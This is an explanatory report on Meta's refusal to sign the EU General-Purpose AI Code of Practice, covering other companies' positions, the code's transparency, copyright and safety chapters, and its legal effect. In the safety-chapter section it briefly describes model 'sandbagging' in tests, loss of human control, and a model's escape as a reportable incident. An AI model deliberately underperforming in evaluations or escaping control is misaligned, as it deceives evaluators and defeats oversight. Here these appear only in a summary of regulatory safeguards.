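# Meta's refusal to sign the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

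## What did Meta refuse to sign, and what did each company say?

On 18 July 2025 Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced that it would not sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code is a voluntary way for developers of large AI models to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence. The Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others signed, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed one of the code's three chapters.

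### Kaplan's post

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal in a LinkedIn post. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes his two objections, that the code brought "legal uncertainties for model developers" and that some of its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also warned, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice citing legal uncertainty*, that the code could slow AI progress in Europe and affect European companies.

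Kaplan did not specify which measures he meant. He cited no chapter of the code or article of the law, so readers could not tell whether he objected to the measures on copyright, safety testing or paperwork. This makes his claim about scope hard to check, because each measure has to be checked separately.

The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the entry for Meta's German subsidiary in the German parliament's lobby register, lists a three-page paper that the company sent to the federal economics ministry on 5 September 2025. Meta wanted the Commission to revise and harmonise several documents, including the code, the guidelines on general-purpose AI models and the "transparency templates". The register's short description of the project doesn't mention any individual measure.

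A better code would probably not have satisfied Meta. In *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a two-page paper it sent to Germany's digital ministry in March 2026, the company objected mainly to the law rather than the code. It asked for a pause in the whole framework, including the rules for general-purpose models, until at least August 2028. Meta said that companies needed time to prepare and that lawmakers should first carry out the competitiveness review that it thought should have come with the original proposal.

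### The law and the code

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. One group of duties covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Meta AI, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. These duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name.

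Every provider must comply with Article 53, which covers documentation, copyright and training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of "models with systemic risk", the most capable class. The law presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps).

These rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, two weeks after Kaplan's post. The AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises providers of general-purpose models, could not enforce them until later. IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, gives the delay as one year for new models and two years for models already on the market.

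The code sets out how a provider can meet those duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that over 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model providers, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups, while Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the number as "nearly 1,000". The experts chaired four working groups and went through three drafts. They invited participants to send written comments on the last, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by 30 March. The final version was due in May, according to *EU Commission publishes its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. It came out on 10 July, which left companies about three weeks to decide whether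 to sign before the rules started to apply.

AI companies helped shape the code that Meta refused to sign, and some critics thought they had too much influence. Before the final text appeared, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation into the drafting process. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reported their conclusion that big technology companies had enjoyed structural advantages from early on and had lobbied the Commission to weaken the code. That conclusion is unsurprising from groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, but Google also thought the text had moved in a direction it liked.

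The code has three chapters. The ones on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and the one on safety and security is for providers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president for technology, described the code as a step towards advanced models that are "not only innovative but also safe and transparent", according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance*.

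Declining to sign the code does not exempt a company from the AI Act, so Kaplan's post was not a refusal of the EU's AI rules as such. *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025), a Reuters report carried by The Star the day after the post, listed Meta among the companies to which the law would apply, along with OpenAI, Google's owner Alphabet, Anthropic and Mistral. Companies that don't sign forgo the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Claims Journal's *EU Code of Practice to Help Form AI Rules* (2025), which appeared the day the code was published.

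### The "Stop the Clock" letter

Kaplan presented Meta as one of many unhappy companies. He pointed to a letter in which some of Europe's largest businesses had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". Their chief executives had addressed it to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and published it on 3 July, a week before the code came out. The companies behind it included Airbus, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and TotalEnergies, as RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* reported. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, and Mistral, France's leading AI developer, also backed it.

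How many signed? Kaplan's figure is usually given as 44, although the copy of his post in LatestLY's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI code of practice* has "over 40". The press counts vary just as much:

- SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025), following the Financial Times, has the chief executives of 44 companies.
- The Sun's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* has 46 top executives.
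- heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* also has 46, but counts heads of "companies, forums and associations".
- Quinn, in *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act*, has 49 business leaders.

The figure of 44 comes from a respectable source but is at the low end of the reported counts. The wording in heise online may explain part of the difference, since some of the signatories evidently led associations. Kaplan also got one name slightly wrong, listing Siemens where RCR Wireless lists Siemens Energy, a separate company.

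The executives asked for simpler rules and a two-year pause in the AI Act itself. The pause would have covered the duties for general-purpose models due in August 2025 and those for "high-risk" AI systems due a year later. They complained that regulation was unclear and overlapping. They could not have been complaining about the contents of the final code, because it had not yet been published on 3 July. Kaplan accurately described the letter as a call to delay the regulation, but he used it to support a decision about the code, for which it is weak evidence. Mistral, for example, signed the letter and about a week later became the first leading AI developer to commit itself to the code.

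When Kaplan cited the executives' letter, Meta had already been asking for the same delay for some time. Its German subsidiary sent a paper titled "Why Europe needs to 'Stop the Clock' and rethink the AI Act" to the digital ministry on 19 May 2025 and to members of the German parliament four days later. The paper, which the Bundestag (2026) has published, opens with Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness and treats the AI Act as a prime example of the overlapping regimes and onerous obligations that Draghi had criticised. On 26 June CCIA Europe, a trade association that represents Meta along with Amazon, Apple and Google, also called for a halt, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act*. None of this proves that Meta was involved in the executives' letter, since the slogan was circulating in Brussels and Berlin that summer.

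The Commission turned the demand down. In June it had still been open to a pause if the tools for compliance were not ready in time, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). After the letter, it ruled out a general grace period, at least "at this stage", as Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* put it. The code was one of those tools, so the argument that they weren't ready became much weaker once it was published.

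### What the other companies said

When Kaplan wrote his post, hardly any large developer had taken a public position. Mistral had committed to the code, and OpenAI followed on 11 July. MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) counts OpenAI as the second leading company to do so. Google and Anthropic had not announced a decision. Meta refused before the industry had agreed to sign, though within two weeks it looked as if Meta had broken ranks.

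OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* announced the company's "intention to sign", provided that the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the current version. One reason was that OpenAI already did much of what the code contains. It mentioned its Preparedness Framework, a published protocol for handling the risks of its most advanced models, and its "system cards", which describe what each major model can do and what risks the company has tested for. Most of the statement is an offer to build data centres, work with schools and help fund start-ups in Europe. OpenAI also complained that regulation had too often taken "the limelight" in Europe, and said that compliance with the code and the Act had to be as simple as possible for smaller European firms.

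Microsoft commented on the same day as Meta. "I think it's likely we will sign. We need to read the documents," its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters. He added that Microsoft wanted to find a way to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with the industry. Microsoft later signed the code.

Anthropic followed on 21 July, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its statement was the warmest of the group. Anthropic argued that the code advances transparency, safety and accountability, and it welcomed the requirement that developers document how they assess and reduce severe risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company had done this since 2023 under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and it wrote that the code's safety frameworks build on that policy. The safety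 chapter therefore made Anthropic's existing practice a common standard for its competitors, which gave the company commercial reasons to support the code besides the ones it stated. Anthropic also asked for flexibility because, it argued, methods for assessing these risks were still immature. It had revised its own policy several times after trying it out.

On 30 July, Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, announced in a short blog post that Google would sign the code, though much of the post was criticism. He thought the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals than the first, but still feared that the Act and the code would slow down AI in Europe. *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* lists three concerns: departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. The first is close to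 Kaplan's charge that the code goes beyond the law, but is more useful because it identifies a specific area of law. Google still signed, and promised to work with the AI Office on keeping the code "proportionate". Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that day that Meta was at that point the only American technology giant to have announced a refusal.

xAI took a middle course a day later. It would sign the Safety and Security chapter, it wrote on X, because it supports AI safety. About the remainder it was harsher than Kaplan had been. Other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and the copyright provisions were plainly an "over-reach", according to the statement in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). This left xAI with the task of proving by other means that it meets the law's duties on transparency and copyright.

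The companies' complaints differed less than their decisions. Google and xAI both objected to the copyright provisions, and OpenAI wanted simpler rules. Google and OpenAI still signed the whole code, and xAI signed the chapter that most concerns advanced models. Meta refused to sign, although its criticism was similar to theirs, as far as one can judge from a post with so little detail.

### The list of 1 August 2025

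On 1 August, a day before the rules began to apply, the Commission confirmed the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance and published its first list of signatories. The 26 companies on the list included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Meta.

Vice President JD Vance had attacked "excessive" European regulation in February, and now the American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Taken literally, the accusation is hard to reconcile with Meta's public refusal two weeks earlier. Companies did face a softer kind of pressure, though. Bertuzzi also reported that those that signed could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, which a company would have had to consider when deciding whether to sign.

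## What does the code require, and what does signing change?

The code has twelve commitments. Ten are in the safety and security chapter, which is meant only for providers of models with systemic risk, and the transparency and copyright chapters have one each. A company with a small model therefore takes on much less by signing than OpenAI or Google did.

### Transparency

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) consists mostly of a form where providers can keep the documentation they need under the AI Act in one place. The Model Documentation Form covers the model's size, design and licence, the training process, the sources of the data, and the computing power and electricity used in training. Its example of a model name is Meta's "Llama 3.1-405B". A signatory can record the same information in another format. Many fields have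 a recommended length, and these lengths add up to about 3,000 words. That is not much writing for a company that can train a large model, although collecting the figures will take longer.

Crosses beside each item show who can receive it: the AI Office, national authorities, or "downstream providers" (companies that build their own AI systems on the model). The AI Office can get the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) to two significant figures, while the others get only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. Downstream providers don't get figures for training compute or energy use.

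Signatories do not have to publish any of the information in the form. They give downstream providers the part meant for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office must request information, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for the items it strictly needs. A downstream provider can also request more information if it needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to meet its own legal duties. The signatory then has 14 days to answer, barring exceptional circumstances, and can still protect its trade secrets.

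Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this chapter if they meet the conditions in the Act, unless the model has systemic risk.

### Copyright

Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, companies can copy works for "text and data mining" if they have lawful access to them and the rightsholder has not opted out. The AI Act requires every provider to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and with these opt-outs in particular. Signatories of the code's copyright chapter agree to put this policy in a single document and assign responsibility for it within the company.

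The most detailed measures concern web crawlers, the programs that collect material from websites. A signatory's crawlers must not bypass paywalls or similar barriers, and they must skip websites that European courts or public authorities recognise as persistent copyright infringers on a commercial scale. They must also follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers should not access, and other machine-readable opt-outs that standards bodies have adopted or that rightsholders widely use. The signatory must publish information about its crawlers and how they handle opt-outs.

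The crawling measures apply only to crawling that a signatory does itself or commissions. If it trains on a dataset that somebody else scraped, rightsholders have to rely on ordinary copyright law. This gap is sizeable because developers often use such datasets.

Signatories also agree to take proportionate technical steps to stop their models from unlawfully reproducing protected training content, and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms. For open-source models, a warning in the documentation can replace the prohibition. Signatories must also give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain electronically, and must deal with complaints "within a reasonable time", which is vaguer than the 14 days for downstream providers.

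A company could do everything in the code's copyright chapter and still lose a copyright case. The recitals state that following the code does not in itself mean complying with copyright law, which is for the courts to interpret.

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of its training data, using a template from the AI Office, as the text in the European Commission's *Article 53* shows. Meta therefore could not avoid the summary by refusing to sign the code, and the exemption for open-source models doesn't cover it. Some press reports in July 2025 mistakenly listed the summary among the duties that come with signing.

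### Safety and security

The third chapter is about 40 pages long, and its chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure that starts well before a model's release and continues for as long as the model is on the market.

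A signatory begins by writing a Safety and Security Framework, its general plan for managing the risks of its models. In it, the company must explain when it will test a model, who is responsible for which risks, and what level of risk it will accept. It must also estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has so far. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

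Next the company identifies the risks of the particular model. It has to look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and it must always consider these four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
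- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The company then evaluates the model for each risk and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Weak testing would make a dangerous model look safe, so the testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities. They must be at least as good at this as the people who might plausibly misuse the model. They must also guard against "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. For most risks and methods, the chapter treats 20 business days as enough time for the evaluations.

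The results are useful only if the company has decided beforehand what would count as too dangerous, so the framework must set measurable tiers of model capability for each of the four risks, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company compares its results with these tiers and adds a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that might fail. It can go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

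Each company sets its own tiers, so two signatories could test similar models and reach different decisions. The AI Office can see the reasoning, and a company that changes its framework has to explain how and why in a changelog. This makes it harder for a company to quietly relax its criteria when a model fails them, but it doesn't guarantee that the criteria were strict to begin with.

Safeguards come in two kinds. Safety measures affect what the model does or who can use it. Examples include filtering its training data, monitoring its outputs, and releasing it to a few vetted users first. Security measures protect the model from theft. They have to withstand insiders as well as outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The security commitment ends when a company publishes the model's parameters for download, because anyone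 can then get them. It also doesn't apply to models less capable than one anyone can already download.

The company must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report contains the company's argument that the risks are acceptable, the evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any reports from outside testers. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. It generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models, and sooner if something undermines its argument. The company has to publish only a summary, with sensitive details removed, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

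After release, the company monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm, and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
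| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its own escape | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger a report. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

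### Outside testers and whistleblowers

Besides running their own tests, signatories must have independent experts evaluate the model before release, unless one of two exemptions applies. Samwald and colleagues' definition of independence excludes anyone who depends on the company financially or operationally.

One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company must know the earlier model well, and the new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. It must also have no known differences that would make it materially riskier. The earlier model must either have been through the whole procedure or have already been on the market when the code came out, provided there is no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. This exemption makes sense for minor variants of a model, but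 it means that some of the earlier models have never gone through the procedure.

The other exemption lets companies release a model without outside evaluation if they look for qualified evaluators and find none. They have to start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the model's risks. How often companies use this exemption will depend on how many qualified evaluators there are and how hard the companies look.

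Outside testing continues after release, when signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Signatories must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

The code gives whistleblowers weaker protection. Signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The chapter's examples of what indicates one include telling staff every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who report risks to the authorities, but these are not separate commitments. The enforceable protection comes from the EU's whistleblower directive and national law. The chairs thought this left gaps, and in their statement they recommended that the AI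 Office set up a dedicated channel for anonymous whistleblower reports.

### An example: Llama 3.1 405B

Which chapters apply to a model depends largely on how much computation went into training it. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a piece of text about the length of a short word. Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in that family:

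6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This is nearly four times the 10^25 threshold, so the law would presume that the model has systemic risk. Meta released the parameters for anyone to download, but the documentation duties would still have applied, because the open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. If Meta had signed the whole code, all three chapters would have applied to such a model, though the security commitment would have applied only until the parameters were public.

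A model with 70 billion parameters and the same amount of training data would take about 6.6 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the threshold. The copyright chapter would still apply to it. So would the transparency chapter, unless the model's licence qualified as free and open-source.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, a year before the code existed, and the computation used to train leading models has grown since. The chairs warned in their statement that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the European Commission to limit the duties to the most advanced ones. The threshold was still 10^25 in the Commission's Q&A on the code, updated on 20 July 2026.

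### The legal effect of signing

Signing takes little effort. Somebody with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, completes a form and sends it to the AI Office. There is no deadline. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can leave out chapters, as xAI did with two, or withdraw its signature at any time.

Under Article 53(4) of the AI Act, providers "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Signing the code isn't enough, because the provider also has to follow it. Even adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the objectives at the start of the code's chapters. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, have a stronger effect. A provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the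 authorities must start from the assumption that it complies with the duties the standard covers. Article 55 has the same arrangement for models with systemic risk.

Lawyers sometimes blur this difference. The law firm RPC told clients in *Navigating the AI Act* (2025) that providers who sign the code and comply with it "will be deemed to comply" with the Act's duties for general-purpose models. That is closer to the effect of a harmonised standard. The difference may be small in practice. The Commission could still fault a company that had followed the code, but doing so would be awkward because it has confirmed that the code is adequate.

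The August 2025 confirmation did not make the code binding on everyone. Under Article 56 as it stood at the time, the AI Office and the AI Board assessed whether a code covered the duties in the Act. The Commission could separately approve a code by an implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU, according to the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the text. The assessment of adequacy did not require this approval.

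Signatories mainly get a more predictable regulator. On 17 July 2025, the day before Kaplan's post, the European Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they kept to the code. The AI Office also chairs the Signatory Taskforce, where signatories can discuss how to apply the code, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

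Signatories also got some leniency in the first year, though the Commission's two sets of answers differ on how much. According to the FAQ on signing, the AI Office would "not necessarily" treat a signatory that was slow to implement the code as having broken its commitments. According to the general Q&A, the office would not treat the signatory that way at all, nor fault it for violating the Act. The difference matters little now because the period ended on 2 August 2026.

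A company that doesn't sign can comply with the law in other ways, but it has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. It must report its measures to the AI Office and is expected to explain how they satisfy the law. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares the company's measures with those in the code, so a non-signatory may still end up going through the code measure by measure.

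The Commission also warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. The common claim that Meta faces "more scrutiny" is based on this warning about what may happen. The Act itself sets no harsher rules for companies that refuse to sign.

### Fines and dates

Signing the code doesn't change the maximum fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover above €500 million, 3% is the higher figure. The Commission can fine providers for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, and also for ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. A company that gets more requests therefore has more chances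 to incur a fine.

Signing the code could lower a company's fine, but Article 101 doesn't require a reduction. It requires the Commission to take into account the commitments a company made in a code of practice when setting a fine. Many people read this as a discount for signatories, and a company that had followed the code in good faith would have a reasonable case for one. The wording would also allow the Commission to hold a broken commitment against a signatory.

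The Commission's powers over signatories and non-signatories are otherwise the same. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows the Commission to demand as much access to a model as the provider's own employees have. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and there is a risk of serious damage. A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

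The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for new models since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the law, describes it as postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems, which fall under a separate part of the Act. In its July 2026 Q&A, the Commission kept the 2026 and 2027 dates for general-purpose models.

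## Does the code create legal uncertainty and go beyond the AI Act?

Kaplan was right that parts of the code go further than the wording of the AI Act, but this matters less than his post implied because signing is voluntary. His complaint about uncertainty was fair when he made it but weakened two weeks later. Refusing to sign also did not give Meta clearer rules.

### The code beside the text of the Act

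The Act is brief on subjects that the code covers in detail. Its copyright duty is one clause of Article 53, and Article 55 lists four duties for models with systemic risk. Judging by the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, the amending law of July 2026 did not change these duties.

| Subject | The AI Act | The code |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools", including adversarial testing (Article 55) | Have independent experts evaluate the model, unless an exemption applies |
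| Limits on risk | "Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" (Article 55) | Set measurable risk tiers in advance, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable |
| Piracy sites | Have a policy to comply with EU copyright law (Article 53) | Keep crawlers away from sites that courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers |
| Infringing outputs | The same copyright policy | Build technical safeguards and prohibit infringing uses |
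| Whistleblowers | The EU whistleblower directive applies (Article 87) | Promote a healthy risk culture, with non-retaliation as one example |

Outside testing is the code's clearest addition to the Act. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but it doesn't specify who should do it. The Act mentions outside testers only in its preamble, which explains the law but creates no duties. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page reads "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", which leaves the choice open. Writing about the code's first draft, The Decoder also noted that the Act did not yet provide for external audits. A company's interest in finding its own model safe is a good reason to add outside testing, but it doesn't show that the law already required it.

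The code's risk tiers mostly add detail to a vague duty in the Act. A company can't sensibly "assess and mitigate" a risk without some idea of how much is too much, and under the Act a code should provide that detail. Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, a copy of the provision on codes of practice, lists "measures, procedures and modalities" for managing systemic risks among the things a code should cover. The code goes further than the Act by having signatories promise not to continue developing, selling or using a model whose risks they find unacceptable. That promise has some basis in the Act, since Article 55 mentions risks from development, but the Act's duty is to mitigate the risks and includes no explicit rule about stopping.

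The commitment to avoid piracy sites is close to what copyright law already requires. Text and data mining requires lawful access to the works, and a site that a court has found to be a persistent infringer is unlikely to offer it. The commitment became firmer late in the drafting. The third draft, which the European Commission (2025) published in March, only required signatories to make "reasonable efforts" to exclude such sites, and it only covered sites with "no substantial legitimate uses". The final text drops both qualifications but adds that the infringement must be persistent and repeated.

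Kaplan has a better case on outputs. The Act's copyright clause singles out rightsholders' opt-outs, which concern training, and doesn't mention what a model produces. Output that reproduces a protected book can still infringe copyright, so a copyright policy that didn't cover outputs would be incomplete. For a company's own products, the code only makes the duty more specific. But the code's copyright chapter, as published on the Future of Life Institute's site, also applies its measure on outputs when a different company has built the model into its product. That makes the developer partly responsible for preventing infringements by its customers, a responsibility that is hard to find in Article 53.

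The whistleblower passages add almost no binding obligations. Samwald and colleagues state in the recitals of the safety chapter that the measure on risk culture does not change the directive or Article 87, so a company would gain very little by staying out of the code to avoid protecting whistleblowers.

Some of the code's additions to the Act have attracted less attention. A signatory's Model Report must outline the techniques it plans to use to develop the model over the next six months, and how its future models may differ from its current ones. The signatory must also tell the AI Office about material changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a new architecture that makes models much more efficient. This information would help a regulator prepare for new risks, but companies would not want competitors to see it. Article 55 requires companies to assess risks and report serious incidents,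 but does not explicitly require them to disclose research plans. The Act's confidentiality rules protect what the AI Office receives, which answers part of the objection.

CCIA Europe, Meta's trade association, was more specific than Kaplan. In *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, written for a privacy professionals' association, Andrews reports that CCIA Europe's Boniface de Champris found the final code overly prescriptive and beyond the Act's scope. He thought the safety measures had become simpler but the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse. He had a point about complaints, because Article 53 doesn't mention a complaints procedure, but it does require companies to respect opt-outs using "state-of-the-art technologies".

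Not every alleged excess is in the code. *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, objects that the code instructs developers to make sure that opting out of AI training doesn't make a website harder to find through search engines, which Bruegel considers an extension of copyright law. However, the code only "encourages" companies with search engines to do this. The drafters had softened another measure in the same way. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) noted that the third draft no longer required signatories to publish their copyright policy but only encouraged it, which the firm thought sensible because the Act doesn't require publication.

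### Does it matter if a voluntary code goes further?

Article 56 requires a code to cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. This is a minimum, so the drafters did not break the Act merely by including more. Meta could reply that "at least" was meant to prevent gaps, not to let drafters create new duties, since the same article describes the purpose of codes as the "proper application" of the Act. Both readings are reasonable.

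The dispute has limited legal importance because a company can promise more than the law requires without changing the law for anyone else. OpenAI and Google's agreement to outside evaluation did not make it compulsory for Meta. Even a signatory that skipped an evaluation would break its commitment but not necessarily the Act, and the fines are for breaches of the Act.

Meta's objection is more persuasive as a prediction of how the Commission will behave. If officials treat every difference in a gap analysis as a deficiency, the code's additions to the Act will become something close to law without a vote in the European Parliament. Meta can answer that Article 53 allows "alternative adequate means" and that a measure the Act doesn't require can't be necessary for adequacy. That argument is respectable, but the Commission is the first to judge whether it succeeds.

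### How uncertain was the law on 18 July 2025?

A company deciding whether to sign on the day of Kaplan's post had incomplete information. The Commission and the AI Board had not yet endorsed the code, and the rules were due to apply in 15 days. According to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the Commission would not delay the rules but was still willing to discuss when the code would take effect, and suggested the end of 2025.

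The Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose models that same day. Companies needed them to know whether the duties applied to them. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that the guidelines interpret the obligations and the code offers measures for meeting them. The guidelines cover who counts as a provider and what counts as placing a model on the market. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. This mattered to the many businesses that adapt models such as Llama.

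Marco Leto Barone of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, had said a week earlier that clear guidelines were essential for understanding the scope of the code's measures, Andrews reports. Kaplan announced Meta's refusal on the day the guidelines appeared, which left little time to consider whether they helped. Meta also had no need to decide in July if it was worried only about the missing endorsement.

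The wording of the code is a more lasting source of uncertainty. Signatories to the safety chapter accept "purposive interpretation", which means reading each measure in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk. Many measures require whatever is "appropriate", which the glossary on the Future of Life Institute's site defines to include methods that go "beyond the state of the art" where needed. "State of the art" itself means more than best practice, so a company could do everything its competitors do and still not be sure it had done enough. Lawyers at Paul, Weiss saw "a lack of clarity" about what companies' safety frameworks should contain, and thought the Commission might be hoping the industry would reach a consensus.

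The code is flexible because a fixed list of tests, though easier to follow, would soon be out of date, and companies could train their models to pass the tests. Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty is also in tension with CCIA's complaint that the code is too prescriptive. Both can be true of different measures, but more precise wording would have made the code more prescriptive.

### What the endorsement settled

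Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* records that the Commission and the AI Board endorsed the code on 1 August. Signatories then knew that the regulator accepted the code as a way to comply. They also knew that the Commission would not use its fallback power under Article 56, which allowed it to impose common rules on every provider, including Meta, if the code was late or inadequate.

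The endorsement gave signatories no immunity. The Commission's opinion does not bind courts, and a court could find that Article 55 requires more than the code does.

The code can also change. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage reviews of the code, particularly as new standards emerge. The chairs of the safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. A signatory that dislikes a revision can withdraw, but by then it may have organised its testing and paperwork around the old version.

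### Is it clearer outside the code?

A company that does not sign the code avoids its open-ended promises but must still comply with the AI Act, which is also open-ended. Articles 53 and 55 do not define "adequate" means of compliance, and the Commission judges a company's approach after the company has chosen it. The code is therefore more predictable for most developers. A company whose practices differ greatly from the code might still prefer to defend its own methods rather than promise to adopt someone else's.

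Much of the uncertainty comes from the Act. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), a law journal article, argues that the term "systemic risk" is a placeholder for unknown harms from these models. In finance, where the term is well established, it refers to failures that spread from one institution to others, and researchers can study past crises. The Act uses it for nearly any large effect on society. Carey cites one taxonomy with thirteen potential causes of systemic risk and fifty supporting factors. He also objects that the Act classifies a model as either having systemic risk or not, with no levels in between.

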